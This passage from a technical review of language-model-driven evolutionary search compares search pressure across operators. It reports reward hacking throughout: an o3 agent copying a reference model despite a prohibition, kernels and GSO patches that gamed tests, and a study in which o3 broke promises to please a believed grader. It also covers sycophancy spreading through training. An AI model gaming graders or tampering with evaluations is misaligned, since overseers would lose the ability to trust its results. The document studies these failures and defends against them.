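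A better test of whether the model has merely misunderstood the task is to tell it that the shortcut is forbidden. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* tested this with an agent that had to make a training script run faster. The agent copied the finished reference model instead of training one, and adding a sentence that forbade this and told it to train its own model made no difference. BlueDot's account of the experiment reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in all ten runs with the original prompt, as judged by another language model. The result is evidence against the idea that clear instructions are enough to prevent cheating, but the test was small, had no large-scale human check of the judge's verdicts, and used a single agent instead of an evolutionary loop.

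In an evolutionary search, the same test would also require researchers to examine every proposal, including those the search discarded, because selection can keep an exploit even if the model follows the prohibition nearly every time. They would then have to ask the model, in a separate call, whether each proposal does the intended task. If the model classified its own exploits as failing the task but kept proposing them as often as before, misunderstanding would be an unlikely explanation.

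### Stricter checks, new inputs and reading the code

The best repair is a score that provably can't be better than the true value, like the corrected triangle score. Where no such score is available, exact arithmetic can prevent rounding errors, but it is slow. For the uncertainty inequality, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast evaluator, which they call leaky, and a slower one that used exact fractions. In a problem about polynomials, they measured each candidate at relatively few points during the search and checked the results at more points afterward. A strict check at the end keeps false results from being accepted, but it can't recover the search time lost to exploiting the faster score.

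After the AI CUDA Engineer incident, Lange and colleagues built a stricter kernel benchmark. It varies the starting values, tests correctness under several input settings and measures running time in more than one way. The largest speedup on this benchmark was about 2.5 times, far more believable than 381 times.

They then tested the evolved kernels on input sizes the search had not used. Kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while one for a more complex image-recognition block kept it. Testing on held-out inputs can thus reveal candidates that do the task correctly but are fast only where the search measured them, which is a narrower failure than cheating. AlphaEvolve produced a similar case on a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The evaluator scored its programs only on grids whose side was a perfect square, and one program was optimal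 on all of these grids but inconsistent on other sizes.

Held-out tests expose an exploit only if they differ from the evaluator in a way that affects the exploit. New input sizes would not expose a kernel that evades the correctness check on every size, but reading its code might. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the code of Sakana AI's published kernels. For each of 59 problems, it started with the fastest kernel marked correct. If the review found that the kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, it rejected that kernel and moved to the next fastest. This order makes sense because exploits are most likely to be at the top of the ranking.

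Language models can do some of this reading. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a detector for GSO, a set of tasks in which models try to make existing software faster. Models had tampered with the evaluation, tuned code to the tests and removed features to fake improvements. The detector has GPT-5 examine the changes that pass the tests and decides by majority vote whether each one is a reward hack.

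Lange and colleagues also added language-model verifiers to their search to reject doubtful kernels before they ran on the graphics processor. Separate verifiers checked for compilation errors, memory errors and wrong numerical results, with accuracies of 82%, 80% and 73% respectively. On forward operations, the verifiers raised the share of working kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. These tests covered ordinary mistakes, so they don't show how well the verifiers would catch a deliberate exploit.

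A verifier inside the loop also becomes part of the score. Suppose it misses 20% of exploits and its errors are independent. If the search proposes 20 different exploits, at least one will get through 99% of the time, and selection will favor it. Reviewing only the final winner gives the search less opportunity to adapt to the reviewer. Zhong and colleagues instead harden an evaluator by using attempts to cheat it, so that people don't have to patch every task by hand.

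## How the search pressure compares with random mutation, repeated sampling and training

A search can find an exploit or a legitimate solution by making many attempts or by choosing them well. Its strength, the best score reached for a given number of evaluations, doesn't show which of these led to the result. Assessing its cleverness requires separately measuring how likely a single proposal is to improve on its parents, and explaining why.

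Neither the strength nor the cleverness of an operator is a fixed property. Oved and colleagues found a task on which the search strategy that did worst with one run did best with forty, so claims about strength have to specify a budget. The chance of an improvement falls during any successful search because good parents are hard to beat, so a fair test of cleverness gives both operators the same parents. It also matters why an operator succeeds. Kwon and colleagues changed the scores while keeping the parents the same, which helps show whether the model used the scores.

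*Greedy Is a Strong Default* compared the effect of the model's proposals with that of the rule for accepting them. One version of its search accepted only improvements, and another used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate. In tuning a machine-learning program, the choice of rule changed the final test score by 0.0001, far less than the model's first proposal did. The paper concludes that the quality of the proposals drives the result. But both versions kept most of their progress, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a search keeps none.

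### Five improvements

The calculation that compared repeated sampling with keeping each improvement can also be used to compare operators. If a program needs five improvements and each proposal adds the next one with probability 0.05, a search that keeps its progress needs 100 proposals on average (5/0.05), while a search that starts over each time needs about 3.2 million (1/0.05⁵).

This assumes that every improvement raises the score, that the evaluator makes no mistakes, that the search never loses an improvement and that proposals are independent. Only the chance of each improvement varies in the table, and all the probabilities are invented.

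| Operator | Chance of each improvement | Proposals if the search keeps progress | Attempts if it starts over each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 0.001 | 5,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Language model | 0.05 | 100 | 3.2 million |
| The same model, helped by a scored history | 0.1 | 50 | 100,000 |
| Much stronger model | 0.5 | 10 | 32 |

In this example, a random operator that keeps its progress needs 5,000 proposals. A language model that starts over needs 3.2 million, or 640 times as many, even though each of its proposals is 50 times as likely to add an improvement. A search loop can therefore be effective even when its operator is weak. Keeping progress cuts the language model's total from 3.2 million proposals to 100. Adding a scored history that doubles its chance of success only halves that, to 50. With the much stronger model, however, starting over takes only about three times as many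 proposals as keeping progress.

Most of the assumptions favor the loop. In practice, it can't keep an improvement that doesn't show in the score, and proposals aren't independent. A model that keeps returning to the same few programs, as many did in chains of edits without selection, may fail a thousand times at an edit that has a 5% chance in the table. But the example also makes the search find the improvements in a fixed order, which slows it down. If each proposal could add any of the missing improvements, each with probability 0.05, the search would need only about 45 proposals.

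Real tasks fall at both ends of the table. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes agents that write programs to find the short DNA patterns that regulatory proteins recognize. The best of 197 programs, each written in one attempt, scored 0.8757 on the full benchmark. Two kinds of longer run, which kept and revised programs, reached 0.8774 and 0.8740, so revision added almost nothing to the best result. FunSearch's comparison with random search falls nearer the other end, because the random baseline never found a full set, even after trying about 25 times as many programs as FunSearch needed.

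A language model can also be the weaker operator. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) compares OPRO-style searches with classical methods on numerical functions, giving each 1,608 evaluations. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4, had to write lists of numbers directly. Every classical method, even random search, had an average improvement above 0.86 (presumably as a fraction of the possible improvement), and CMA-ES, a standard numerical method, stayed above 0.98. The language models did substantially worse overall, and their results generally declined as the number of dimensions grew. The survey turned off the models' reasoning or set it to the minimum, which may have hurt them. But what models learn from human text helps little in choosing the seventh digit of a coordinate, and a numerical method can adapt its steps to the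 results.

### What a proposal costs

The comparison so far has ignored the difference in price between a model's proposals and random ones. Suppose a call to the language model costs one cent, a random edit costs nothing and each evaluation costs a tenth of a cent. In the five-step example, the model's 100 proposals then cost $1.10 and the random operator's 5,000 cost $5.00. If an evaluation costs a hundredth of a cent, the totals are $1.01 and $0.50, so random mutation is cheaper.

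Brandenberger and colleagues made such costs part of a general model of these searches, the generation–mutation–recombination framework. It has five parts:

- a space of possible candidates
- a hidden objective U that gives each candidate its score
- a collection of operators, each of which takes a fixed number of earlier candidates and draws a new one at random
- a cost for each operator
- a rule that determines what the search observes after each call

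At each step, the search chooses an operator and the earlier candidates to give it. The search's value is E[max U(z)], the expected score of the best candidate z that it produces within a budget. It can score only candidates that its operators produce. This restriction fits language models well, because a search can't find an excellent program that its model never writes, even if that program would be easy to check.

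Besides the theorem about how fast scores can grow, Brandenberger and colleagues proved two results about what a search needs. One is that a search can need all three kinds of operator: generation, recombination and mutation. In their example, candidates are points on a plane. Generation usually produces the point (0, 0) and rarely (1, 0), recombination finds the midpoint of two points, and mutation moves a point upward. The highest score is at a point slightly to the right of zero and halfway up. A search must generate until it finds the rare point, recombine repeatedly to approach the right horizontal position, and then mutate to climb. A search that uses too little of any operator can't reliably get within 10% of the best achievable score.

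The other result concerns variety. The search has to find a hidden string of n bits, and each generated candidate is a clue that says whether some random selection of those bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Recombination adds two clues together to make a third. If the search can keep w clues at a time, the number of calls it needs is proportional to

w + 2ⁿ⁻ʷ

For a 30-bit string, this expression equals 31 with a pool of 30 clues, 1,044 with a pool of 20 and over a million with a pool of 10. No strategy for choosing operators can avoid this growth. Brandenberger and colleagues also proved that if notes of any kind replace the pool, the search still needs exponentially many calls when memory is too small, on the order of n² bits.

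This theorem makes precise the worry that a prompt holds only a few candidates, but its limit applies to everything the search stores. FunSearch puts two programs in each prompt but keeps many more in its islands. The theorem also shows only that some problems require variety. In the hidden-string problem, no clue improves the score until the search has combined enough of them, whereas in most of the searches described here the score rises along the way. This difference may explain why archives of varied programs have helped inconsistently.

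### How far repeated sampling can go

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how far a method has moved a model's output from where it started. If π₀ is the original distribution of answers and π is the distribution after optimization, then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ln(π(x) / π₀(x))]

where the average is over answers x drawn from π. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If a method always returns one particular answer that the original model gives once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

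For repeated sampling there is a simple limit, for which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a proof:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking all possible answers by score, with u = 0 for the worst and u = 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, while the best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near the top. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. With n = 2 million, roughly the number of programs FunSearch needed to find a full admissible set, the limit is 14.5 − 1.0 = 13.5 nats. Ten times as many samples would add 2.3 nats.

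The formula can greatly overstate the divergence, although researchers have often treated it as exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a case in which the error grows without limit. If a model has just two equally likely answers, selection can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even after two million samples. Models often write the same short program many times, so the divergence in real searches may also be well below the formula's value.

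Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that a method with divergence K can raise the average score by at most σ√(2K), if the scores of possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two million samples can therefore gain at most 5.2 standard deviations and 2,000 samples at most 3.6, so taking a thousand times as many samples raises the limit by only 1.6 standard deviations.

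The best-of-n limit doesn't apply to a loop whose proposals shift from round to round, because the formula assumes that all n samples come from one fixed distribution. In the five-step example, the original prompt produces a complete solution once in 3.2 million attempts, so a method that always ends with a complete solution has moved at least ln(3.2 million), or 15 nats, from the original distribution. The loop reaches a complete solution in about 100 proposals. The limit for the best of 100 independent samples is 3.6 nats, and even two million samples would contain a solution only 46% of the time. Each improvement the loop keeps changes the prompt, which makes a complete solution 20 times as likely in the next sample.

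The formula still applies within a round. If a search writes four children of each parent and replaces the parent with the best child, selection adds at most ln 4 − 3/4 = 0.64 nats in that round. But the limits add up across rounds, and two million samples make 500,000 rounds, so the total limit is about 318,000 nats, far too high to restrict anything. This limit is also on the distance from a different baseline, the candidates the search would reach over the same rounds if it picked a child at random each time.

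A chain of edits without selection can move very far from the original distribution and gain nothing, so a large divergence isn't in itself a sign of strength. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran into the same problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* when they compared repeated sampling with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning starts each step from the model that the previous step produced, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. It improved the score less than repeated sampling did for the same divergence. They concluded that KL divergence is useful for tracking a single method but shouldn't be used to compare different ones. A loop with a frozen model resembles training in that each round builds on the last, although it changes only the text.

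### What training adds

A weight update can use many samples at once. TTT-Discover trains on 512 candidates per step, while OPRO's prompt holds at most 20 and FunSearch's holds two. The effect of training also persists after the run, even with an empty prompt. In matched searches, training has usually improved the final score, though written notes may provide much of the same benefit.

Training can also change the model in ways that no one asked for. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow a trait from one generation to the next. Let s be 1 for answers that show some trait and 0 for the rest, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. The trait's frequency T then changes by

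ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the answers that become more probable tend to show the trait. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and that an update makes those answers 1.5 times as probable because they also happen to be correct more often. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.1, so flattery rises from 20% to 30% of answers, although the reward never measured it.

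Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely predicted the growth in hint-following, which took only 100 updates, each based on 16 questions with eight answers per question.

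By the same arithmetic, a useless phrase can spread through a population of stored programs or prompts because it is part of a prompt that scores well. If the model is frozen, the phrase stays in the stored text, and deleting the population removes it. A habit learned in training is stored in the weights, so it can appear in unrelated work.

One habit of particular concern is reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behavior on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. It's hard to detect because a model that does what its users want and one that tries to please its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents to give them different beliefs. In one experiment, one copy's documents said that the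 grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
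|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version had already broken the promise nearly 87% of the time before reading any documents, so most of its gap came from becoming honest once it believed that honesty is rewarded. In 14 coding tests, the late versions also sided more with the grader on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Their responses to disagreements between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b. A version that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

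It isn't clear how general the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3 that did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a small course project on a different model, so it limits the claim more than it refutes it. The direction of the change also depends on what training rewards. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved behavior well beyond the areas used in training.

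Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits spread. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen reward-seeking, because tracking what the grader rewards is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. If that is the reason, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover may carry less of this risk than general training, because they usually train on one problem, and learning to solve it may be the easier way to score well. Researchers have not yet tested this.

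A search with a frozen model can't make the model more of a reward-seeker, but the model may already be one. Almost every capable model of late 2026 has been through reinforcement learning, and a list of past attempts with their scores makes the grader obvious. If earlier training made a model sensitive to graders, it might pursue the score in such a prompt harder than its instructions call for. Højmark and colleagues' method could be used to test this, by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the evaluator rewards and running the same search with each.

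### When a higher score makes the result worse

Gao and colleagues also measured what happens when a method pushes too hard on a flawed score. They let a large reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, stand in for human judgment and called its verdict the gold score. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimized answers against these proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell, even while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold score:

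- repeated sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. The researchers chose the formula for repeated sampling based on results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under repeated sampling peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This corresponds to a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. By two million samples, the score has fallen to 0.97. The decline is slow because divergence grows with the logarithm of n. A loop that covers the same distance in a few hundred proposals could pass the peak much sooner.

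The two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score instead of divergence. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score. A larger policy (the model that writes the answers) gained less from optimization but didn't over-optimize more.

Noise alone can't explain the decline. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then selecting for a high proxy score still raises the expected gold score by the fraction

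Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

of the apparent gain. With equal variances, half of the gain is real. The best candidate disappoints, as Gideoni and colleagues' chosen scaffolds did, but more selection doesn't make it worse. For the gold score to fall, the proxy has to be wrong in a more systematic way about the highest-scoring candidates.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which EvoTune uses to train its model between rounds of search. Aouad and colleagues developed a theory that also accounts for the amount of data behind the proxy. It predicts that the best achievable gain grows like √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of human-style comparisons in the training data. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, more optimization can't increase this gain. Going from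 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M only from 6.4 to 12.6.

The experiment testing this prediction used up to 8,192 samples per prompt and an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights samples instead of training a model. The predicted formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the main test, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. The theoretical limit holds for any search against a proxy that receives no new information, so it doesn't apply to AlphaEvolve's kernel tests, for example, where each evaluation measures running time afresh.

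Nobody seems to have measured such curves for loops that feed scored candidates back to a frozen model. Many of these loops don't need one, because their evaluators measure exactly what people want. For example, a valid cap set of 512 vectors is a real achievement no matter how much search pressure produced it. For loops with an imperfect score, the only evidence is from individual cases.

*Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval* (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for generative retrieval, in which a model finds a document by writing its identifier. A proxy test measured how often the correct document was among the first 100 results. When the search could change only the training objective, the proxy rose from 52.1% to 53.8%, and recall on the real target fell to 84.5%. When it could change the whole pipeline, the proxy reached 62.9%, and recall on the target fell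 to 76.1%. All five evolved programs scored higher than the starting system on the proxy and lower on the target. Programs with higher proxy scores tended to have lower target scores (a rank correlation of −0.80), though five programs are too few to establish a trend. The study suggests that a proxy can be reliable in a narrow search space and fail in a wider one.

In one run in *The Little Scientist*, the agent improved a program on a quick test with 15 synthetic proteins. On the full benchmark of 53 proteins, the program's score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. This was the steepest drop in the study, and another run rose from 0.859 to 0.874 in its middle stretch, so this example shows a possible outcome, not necessarily a typical one.

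*Janus* (2026) reports a protein design search guided by a proxy trained on sequences close to a natural fluorescent protein. As the search moved away from those sequences, the predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. *Janus* therefore evolves the evaluator along with the candidates, which supplies new information about distant sequences that a frozen proxy lacks.

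Some long searches do not over-optimize. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026), Claude Code evolved agents for tasks such as finding scientific papers. On held-out questions for that task, the score rose at each stage, from 0.048 to 0.255, 0.421, 0.424 and 0.470. The search may have stopped before the score began to fall, or its training questions may have represented the task well enough to prevent a decline.

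A language model might even over-optimize less than random search because it makes fewer attempts. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compared the two at designing transformations for image classifiers. Each candidate got a quick score after one pass of training, and the selected ones got a final score after training for 20 passes. On one dataset, the two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.02), and brute-force search over thousands of candidates had the highest average quick score but the lowest average final score. On another, where the correlation was 0.76, brute force ranked in the middle on both scores. The paper attributes the models' success partly to drawing only a few candidates. But drawing fewer candidates would also protect a random search that stopped early, and the paper says a fair test needs a small random sample of the brute-force candidates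 as a control.

Researchers could measure the missing curve by running repeated sampling, reinforcement learning and a search loop with a frozen model against the same imperfect evaluator, then scoring candidates from every stage on the true objective. Plotting the true score against the proxy score would avoid the problem with KL. Adding a random mutation operator would show whether well-aimed proposals make the true score start to fall at a lower proxy score or only after fewer evaluations.

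The four methods compare as follows:

| | Random mutation | Repeated sampling | Feedback in the prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes between proposals | The parent | Nothing | The parents, scores and notes in the prompt | The weights, and often the parents too |
| Strength | High if trials are cheap and each step raises the score | Grows slowly, with at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats after n samples | No such limit, but depends on steps that raise the score | Usually the highest in matched searches, with more computation |
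| Cleverness | Very low, since edits ignore meaning and score | Comes from what the model already knows | The same knowledge, plus a usually modest gain from past scores | Can rise as the weights change |
| What remains afterward | Stored candidates | The best candidate | Stored candidates and notes | Changed weights, including unintended habits |
| Evidence of over-optimization | Individual exploits | Measured curves | Individual cases, no curve | Measured curves |
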